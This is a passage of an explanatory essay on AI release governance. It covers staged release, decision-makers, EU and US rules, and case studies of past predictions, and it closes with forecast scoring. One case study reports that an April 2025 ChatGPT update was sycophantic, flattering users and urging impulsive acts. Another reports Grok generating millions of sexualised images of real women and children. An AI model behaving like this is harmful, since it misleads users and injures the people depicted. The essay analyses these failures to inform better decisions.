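| Content | A working system, the code, the trained model, or only a paper | Launch without long-term memory |
| Timing | At once, on a fixed date, after a periodic review, after some outside event, or in stages of increasing power | Wait until the council has voted on its budget |
| Distribution | Everyone, people who apply, people with a safety clearance, or a trusted community | Admit 5,000 adults first |

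They argue for caution because of what they call the access ratchet. A capability becomes more dangerous as malicious people learn of it, find it easy to use and find it worthwhile, and wider access is generally impossible to reverse. Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expression on video, had existed for three years without being turned into an easy-to-use product, which made harmful use much less likely. The absence of misuse so far may therefore mean only that a capability is still hard to use.

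Ovadya and Whittlestone did not recommend any one approach, and they took objections to restricting research seriously. Restrictions can concentrate power in a few groups and make an advance seem more frightening than it is. Two harmless pieces of research can combine into something dangerous, and a group that refuses to cooperate can publish anyway. Some goals are both useful and dangerous, such as their example of convincing dialogue, which can support people or manipulate them. Such dialogue is also the main function of an AI companion. Even so, they thought a delay could be worthwhile if people used the time to build defences.

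At the time, OpenAI was releasing GPT-2, an early language model, in successively larger versions. Later work distinguished more levels of access. For example, IST's *A Lifecycle Approach to AI Risk Reduction* (2024) builds on an assessment of six categories of risk at seven levels of access. Staged release is now fairly common, but it often means giving a full-strength model to a few customers first, sometimes to give defenders a head start.

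Governments have begun to choose those customers too. In June 2026, OpenAI gave its GPT-5.6 Sol model to about 20 partners that the US government had approved (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). Earlier that month, Anthropic had taken two new models offline, days after announcing them, to comply with a government order that barred foreign nationals from using them. The government then let one of them, Mythos 5, return for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term norm.

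#### Staging for societal harm

Staged release works well for faults in a model. With 5,000 users, the companion would hold 25,000 conversations a week. At the rates above, it would discourage about one call for help a week instead of 200.

They work less well for harms that depend on scale. If one user in twenty lives in the line's city, the first 5,000 users will include only 250 people there, too few to change its call figures noticeably. The trial would go smoothly, but we would learn nothing about the council. A better second stage would be to secure the line's funding, then open the app to everyone in that one city for six months and compare its calls with those in a similar city without the app.

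The team should write down beforehand what would lead to each decision:

| Decision | Conditions for the companion (invented) |
|---|---|
| Release | The character meets the limits set before testing, and the one-city stage shows no loss of service |
| Limit | The character meets the limits, but nobody yet knows the effect on the line |
| Delay | The character still discourages calls after the fix, or the line's funding is not secure |
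| Cancel | The app can earn money only by keeping distressed people talking |

It also needs conditions for withdrawal, using the triggers it has already agreed for its early signs. Withdrawing a companion can do harm, because some users will lose the only character they talk to at night. The developer might therefore plan to stop new sign-ups first, then restore an earlier version, and close the app only after a month's notice and with extra money for the line. If the developer had let people download the model, these steps would not remove the copies they already had.

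### Who should decide

Developers usually make the decision, and for good reasons. They know the product best, have the staff to test it and can stop a launch the same day. Some scholars think this is the only realistic arrangement because companies have far more expertise than governments. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* argues that this expertise is necessary but not enough. The essay draws on research into corporate self-regulation, which finds that firms lack independence, have routines that can filter out the risk information regulators want, and represent few people beyond their economic stakeholders. The counselling line's callers, for example, are not customers, so their loss would never appear in the companion's sales figures.

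Outside evaluators are more independent. The EU code generally requires them for the most advanced models, but a developer can go without outside tests before release if it searches early and finds nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The code also forbids developers to retaliate against independent evaluators who test a model after its release and follow certain rules. But evaluators depend on the developer for access, and they are usually experts on models. They can measure how often the character discourages a call, but they have no special authority to decide how often is too often.

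A regulator does have that authority, and can impose the same limit on every company. Otherwise, a careful developer may lose its users to a careless one. The difficulty is having enough staff. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter praised the staff of the European AI Office, which oversees these rules, but warned that urgent deadlines left nobody free to study where AI was heading. They endorsed a proposal to expand the office's safety unit to 100 people. A regulator may also care about only some harms, as the American case shows.

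Ovadya would let a representative sample of the public set the limits. Engineers and officials are no better placed than anyone else to decide whether it is harmful for an app to replace some friendships, because that is a question of values. The panel's members are also under no pressure to meet a launch date.

In 2023 Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab convened a panel of about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss chatbots. Most of them accepted chatbots that remember earlier conversations or seem human, as long as users know. These answers are useful to someone designing an AI companion, and they suggest that ordinary people can handle fairly specific questions. But Meta was free to ignore them, and no developer appears to have given a panel the final decision on a launch.

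A random sample can also miss the people with the most at stake. If one resident in a hundred has ever called the counselling line, a panel of 50 has a 61 per cent chance (0.99⁵⁰) of including none of them. Whoever writes the briefing papers has a lot of influence over the panel. A panel that takes three months to convene also can't approve every update.

Ovadya and Whittlestone describe the boards that review medical and behavioural research on human subjects as a possible model for addressing the last problem. These boards exempt low-risk proposals, review those with slightly more risk quickly and examine the rest in full, with outside experts and community members. They can also suspend research they have approved. For the companion, a panel could set the limits once a year after hearing from callers and volunteers. Evaluators would then test the companion against those limits, and the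 chief executive would sign the decision. A new typeface would be exempt from review, but a feature that lets the character ring users at night would need a full review.

### What the rules require in late 2026

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules. Its duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them, including by recalling a model, was due to begin a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers can meet these duties by following the code of practice, which 13 independent experts wrote with input from over 1,000 stakeholders. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) describes the code as voluntary, but the duties are mandatory.

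The code's safety chapter covers only models that pose a "systemic risk", which in the Act means risks from the most capable models. The drafters expected the chapter to apply to between 5 and 15 companies. Before release, a company that signs must identify the risks, develop scenarios, estimate probability and severity, and decide whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, with a safety margin. It may proceed only if they are. Otherwise it must take steps such as withholding, restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model, then reassess it. It must also report to the AI Office why it considers the risks acceptable, what foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgment, and how it decided. Any developer could use those three items as a template.

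Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; large cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. The first three concern catastrophes, and the fourth is societal. Signatories must also consider a longer list of risks, which includes threats to public mental health and democratic processes, and the concentration of power.

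A second condition probably excludes the counselling line, although that list seems to cover it. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a companion could draw callers away using a two-year-old model. The chapter also binds the model's supplier, not the developer of an app built on it, although the supplier should consider foreseeable uses and how many people they reach.

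The Act has separate duties for "high-risk" systems in areas such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. A companion for lonely adults doesn't obviously belong in any of those areas. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, and National Law Review reports that the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

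Impact-assessment standards address societal harm more directly. ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from 2025, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system may affect individuals, groups and society. Such standards are generally voluntary and don't set a limit on acceptable harm. US federal agencies have firmer duties. According to *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, they must test their systems and involve affected people, though they can choose how. Those rules would probably cover a veterans' chatbot like the one Katzman and colleagues imagined, but not a private companion chatbot.

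The main new federal measure for private developers is an executive order of June 2026. O'Brien reports that it set up a framework for the government to spend up to 30 days before release vetting the most advanced systems for national security risks. The order describes participation as voluntary, but OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol that month at the administration's request. In late June, officials had not yet fully developed the framework.

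| Rules | Binding? | Main concern | Would they protect the counselling line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for the most advanced models | Yes, though the code is optional | Catastrophic misuse, loss of control and mass manipulation | Probably not |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | From December 2027 for stand-alone systems | Decisions in areas such as hiring, credit and policing | Probably not |
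| Impact-assessment standards | Generally not | Effects on individuals, groups and society | Only if the developer chooses to use them and acts on the result |
| US vetting framework | Officially not | National security | No |

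## How past predictions compare with what happened

The companion's developer will base its launch decision partly on predictions, for example that night-time calls to the counselling line will fall. Some past predictions about AI's effects on society are now old enough to check. Four of the best-known cases show several places where a prediction, or the response to it, can go wrong. They can't show how often such warnings come true, because people tend to remember the dramatic ones.

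### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually coherent text for its time. The company warned that people could use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. It released only a small version at first, then larger ones in May, August and November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the gaps between releases left time to analyse risks and benefits.

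OpenAI's partners used that time to look for possible harms. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The medium version scored 6.07, the large one 6.72 and the full one 6.91. The small difference between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, but OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

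The delay may have prevented misuse, people may have misused the model without OpenAI noticing, or the model may have been too weak to be worth misusing. The delay is probably the weakest of these explanations, because CSET describes several researchers who reproduced the model in whole or in part during 2019, including one who announced a plan to release a copy in defiance of OpenAI. According to Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI at the time, the misuse the company had feared mostly came much later, with far better systems.

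In 2024, Clark thought that everything on OpenAI's list had happened, but with less effect so far than the company had expected. The most disruptive use had been mass-producing low-quality content to make money online, which was not on the list. OpenAI had imagined an adversary as skilled and well funded as itself, but most misuse came only after tools became as easy to use as ChatGPT. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes Clark's conclusion that forecasters have a poor record of predicting when harms will arrive, how widespread they will be and how severe.

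Clark had helped defend the forecast he was judging, so the admission about timing is more credible. The claim that everything on the list came true is less impressive, because someone was almost certain to use AI to write spam eventually. For the companion, this suggests trusting the list of possible harms more than any date attached to them.

### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

More than four billion people were eligible to vote in 2024, and many experts feared that AI-generated fakes would mislead them. That January, the World Economic Forum called false information the world's most severe short-term risk and warned that AI was amplifying content that "could destabilize societies". *Don't Panic Yet*, a 2025 review of the predictions and the evidence, quotes a warning of a "tech-enabled Armageddon". It also cites a survey in which 86 per cent of AI researchers were significantly or extremely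 concerned about AI and the spread of false information.

Some forecasts were less alarming. In a paper for CSET, Tim Hwang judged that defenders could largely contain crude deepfakes, and that fakes tailored by skilled groups would be the greater threat over time.

An early case seemed to confirm the fears. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. A street magician had made the recording in 20 minutes for $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. The Federal Communications Commission banned robocalls with AI-generated voices, and the consultant behind the calls faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. Late in the US campaign, Google and OpenAI restricted their chatbots from answering questions about the election.

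In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in *WIRED*'s database of AI use in the year's elections. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. For example, one candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used an AI copy of it to talk to voters. For each of the other 39, they estimated that making something similar without AI would have cost a few hundred dollars at most. They also cited a count of false claims about the US election in which "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly edited videos, appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content.

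*Don't Panic Yet* explains the small effect mainly by how hard it is to change anyone's vote. In one study it cites, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months, with minimal effect. A deepfake must compete for the same voters' attention, and the people most willing to believe it often already agree with its message.

This is good evidence against an Armageddon, but weaker evidence that deepfakes did no harm. Nobody measured how many votes each deepfake changed. About two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, when the law restricted campaigning, a fake recording appeared in which a party leader discussed buying votes. The party lost, and Partnership on AI's *How the risk of synthetic media that affects global election information is growing* calls the recording's effect unclear. A researcher told PolitiFact that deepfakes had been quite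 effective at stirring up hostility between parties, which could damage trust without changing who won.

The reviewers were also assessing their own predictions, since both teams had predicted a small effect. Their result applies only to the elections they studied. In April 2026, The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* described a new wave of fakes in that year's US campaign.

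### A flattering update to ChatGPT

OpenAI's own testers warned it about the April 2025 GPT-4o update before launch, but it gave the warning too little weight. The update made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how it flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

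OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used to train the model. The company believes that together the changes weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

Before OpenAI launched the new version of the model, some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and did not mention sycophancy. Staff had been discussing that risk for some time, but no test required for release measured it. The new version did well on the standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it in a trial liked it. In deciding to launch, OpenAI gave the users' response more weight than the testers' concerns.

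OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the update could have reached a huge number of people in even a few days. OpenAI gives no estimate of how many people it harmed.

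The trial could not have settled the testers' doubts, because people often like being flattered, and the flattery probably raised the scores that OpenAI used to check for faults. The companion's developer could make the same mistake by judging the character on the length of its conversations. If the character pleads with users who want to log off and they stay another ten minutes, the pleading will look like an improvement.

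When testers feel uneasy about an update, spending a few days finding out what is bothering them is better than automatically blocking the launch. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, so it is unclear how many good launches an automatic block would prevent. If, for illustration, testers were uneasy about 10 updates and 3 of them proved harmful, blocking all 10 would prevent three bad launches and seven good ones. OpenAI has since said it will treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is hard to quantify and the trial results look good.

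### Grok and images of real people

In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI added an image and video generator to its chatbot, Grok, with a "Spicy" setting that could produce nudity. Users could not yet apply the setting to real photographs they had uploaded. Fifteen organisations pointed out in the Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (14 August 2025) that xAI could remove this limit at any moment. They wrote that doing so "would unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes". RAINN, a large American organisation against sexual violence, also predicted harm in *Grok's 'Spicy' AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse*.

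Safety staff at X, Musk's social network, also repeatedly warned managers that the company's AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, according to Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*. The safety staff had trouble working out which team at xAI to contact. The xAI team responsible for preventing major harms had only two or three members for most of 2025. This account relies partly on anonymous former employees, and neither company responded to the reporters' detailed questions.

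In December, xAI built its image-editing tools into X, where anyone with an account could use them. Demand surged on 31 December after Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, 14 times as many as in the previous nine. Many users asked it to undress women and children in real photographs.

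Several groups tried to measure the harm:

| Who counted | Method | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| *The New York Times* | Two AI models classified 525,000 images, and people checked a selection | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000 images over 11 days | About 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children |

A third analysis, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), covered more than 20,000 images and found people in minimal clothing in 53 per cent of them. The totals differ partly because the groups used different definitions. The figure for children comes from only 101 images in the sample, so chance alone could put the true total anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The people classifying the images also had to judge age by eye.

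X limited the feature to paying users on 8 January and later said it would stop Grok's account on X from producing images of real people in revealing clothing. Grok's separate app and website still let users make sexual images in private. By June, researchers thought new filters had reduced the undressing of real people, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

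The August warning was accurate, except that the images came from Grok's photo editing on X rather than the "Spicy" video setting. More foresight would probably have made little difference, because the people who saw the danger had no power to stop the launch and the company stood to gain from it. Siddiqui and colleagues report that average daily downloads of Grok were 72 per cent higher from 1 to 19 January than on the same days in December. The women and children in the photographs were harmed, and many of them may never have used Grok. But by May, SpaceX, which had bought xAI, had set aside $530 million for legal liabilities connected with Grok.

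### Checking whole lists of harms

Checking every harm listed in a set of impact statements or a risk taxonomy would be a fairer test than picking famous cases. Researchers could count how many of those harms later appeared in incident databases, and how many recorded incidents had not been listed. Such comparisons seem to be rare. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found only "a handful of cases" in which people had used incident data to learn about more than the immediate failure.

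Other research starts with past incidents and derives categories from them. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) describes one study that built a taxonomy of privacy risks from 321 reported incidents and another that built a taxonomy of system failures from 283. These taxonomies can be useful checklists, but their match with the incidents they were built from is not evidence of foresight.

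EU law requires very large platforms such as X to assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three reports had assessed Grok as a risk. In one, X classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. The European Commission opened an investigation into X's assessment in January 2026, and Vergnolle was still waiting for the outcome in December.

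The companion's team could test its own list in the same way. Suppose that a year after launch, independent reviewers identify ten kinds of harm, and four of them each match a different one of the team's twelve full scenarios. The team foresaw 40 per cent of the harms, and a third of its scenarios came true. It should settle the wording of the scenarios before launch, because making a scenario vaguer afterwards, for example by changing it to "some users suffer", could improve both figures.

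The 40 per cent is easier to interpret because the team can investigate why it missed the six harms. The eight scenarios not known to have come true may have been false alarms, but the harms may also have gone unreported, been prevented by the team, or not happened yet.

### Why warnings are hard to score

A warning that prevents harm can look wrong afterwards. PolitiFact notes that the fake Biden call stood out partly because nobody repeated it. The FCC's ban and the criminal charges may have deterred others, or campaigners may have decided that such calls don't work. Katzman and colleagues and Lazar propose giving forecasters credit for prevented harms, but anyone who raised a false alarm could then claim the same credit.

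Some evidence can help separate the two. A log of blocked attempts shows that people were trying to cause the harm. A comparison with a place that had no safeguard is stronger evidence. With Grok, people could compare images from before and after the new filters, so the claim that the filters helped is fairly convincing, but the comparison was possible only because the harm had already happened.

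Vague predictions are a problem because they can never turn out wrong. In *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?* (Farid and McIsaac, 2024), the computer scientist Hany Farid wrote that AI-generated misinformation "will definitely impact" the election, by an unknown amount. A single robocall might be enough to make that true. The World Economic Forum's prediction is even harder to disprove because it uses the word "could". Sceptics can also be vague when they say that people "overestimated" the effect of AI, because most of those people never said how large an effect they expected.

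Checking even a precise prediction requires a reliable record of what happened. Incident databases can miss nearly all cases of a harm, as with the chatbot conversations about suicide that Mengesha and colleagues studied, and this makes accurate warnings look exaggerated. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the *WIRED* database may have many gaps, and another list of deepfakes connected with the 2024 elections had 133 entries, although it covered a longer period. Errors can also inflate a count. Kapoor and Narayanan found that one video in the *WIRED* database used a hired actor and no AI. Counts also depend on the unit used, since a database might record three million Grok images as a single incident.

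### Writing a prediction to score

The companion's team predicted in its premortem that night-time calls to the counselling line would fall by at least 10 per cent. To make this easy to score, it should add exact dates, a source and a probability (all invented):

| Part | What the team writes |
|---|---|
| Event | The line answers at least 10 per cent fewer calls between 10 pm and 6 am than in the same weeks a year earlier |
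| Date | The 26 weeks from 1 February 2027, when the app opens in the line's city |
| Source | The line's own call log, which its manager checks on 1 September |
| Probability | 20 per cent |

The team should also agree what to do if the log becomes unusable, for example because the line changes its opening hours. It could declare the forecast void. The line's manager should keep a dated copy of every forecast, so that the developer can't quietly drop the embarrassing ones.

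A common way to score forecasts is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the score is the squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The team's 20 per cent forecast scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if calls fall by at least 10 per cent and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if they don't. Lower scores are better, and a 50 per cent forecast scores 0.25 either way.

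Squaring the gap rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance is *p* but reports *f*. On average, the forecaster should expect a score of

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term doesn't depend on the reported probability, so the forecaster does best by reporting *p*, which makes the first term zero. If *p* is 0.2, reporting it honestly gives an expected score of 0.16. A manager who reports 0 to reassure the board has an expected score of 0.20, and a campaigner who reports 0.6 to get attention has an expected score of 0.32.

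One score says very little, so the team needs to average many. Here are five invented forecasts for the same 26 weeks:

| Event | Forecast | Did it happen? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night-time calls fall by at least 10 per cent | 20% | Yes | 0.64 |
| Very heavy users reach 4 per cent of an age group for two weeks running | 40% | Yes | 0.36 |
| A council or health service announces that companions will replace counsellors | 30% | No | 0.09 |
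| Reviewers find a discouraged call for help in 3,000 random conversations | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| A newspaper reports that the character revealed a user's secret | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| Average | | | 0.23 |

The average score is barely better than the score from forecasting 50 per cent every time. But if calls had fallen by 9 per cent instead of 10, the first score would have been 0.04 and the average 0.11. With only five forecasts, the team can't tell skill from luck.

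The Brier score also weights every event equally, so a wrong forecast about a newspaper story is penalised as much as one about the line closing. The score is nearly useless for rare disasters, because forecasts of 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent both score almost zero if nothing happens. For such risks, the team can forecast earlier and more common steps, such as a council proposing a cut.

A forecast can score well even if nobody understood the cause. For example, a forecast that calls to a helpline will fall would still count as correct if they fell because a second helpline opened nearby.

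A team can account for harms it helps to prevent by making separate forecasts with and without a safeguard. For example, it might give the line's night shift a 15 per cent chance of closing within two years if the council refuses to sign the funding agreement, and a 3 per cent chance if it signs. If the council signs, the team scores only the 3 per cent forecast and voids the other. The team is then not penalised for predicting a harm it helped to prevent, but it never learns whether 15 per cent was right. It could learn more by making the same forecasts in many cities, but it would need a lot of them. Even if 15 per cent is correct, there is about a one in five chance that ten cities without an agreement would all keep their night shifts open.
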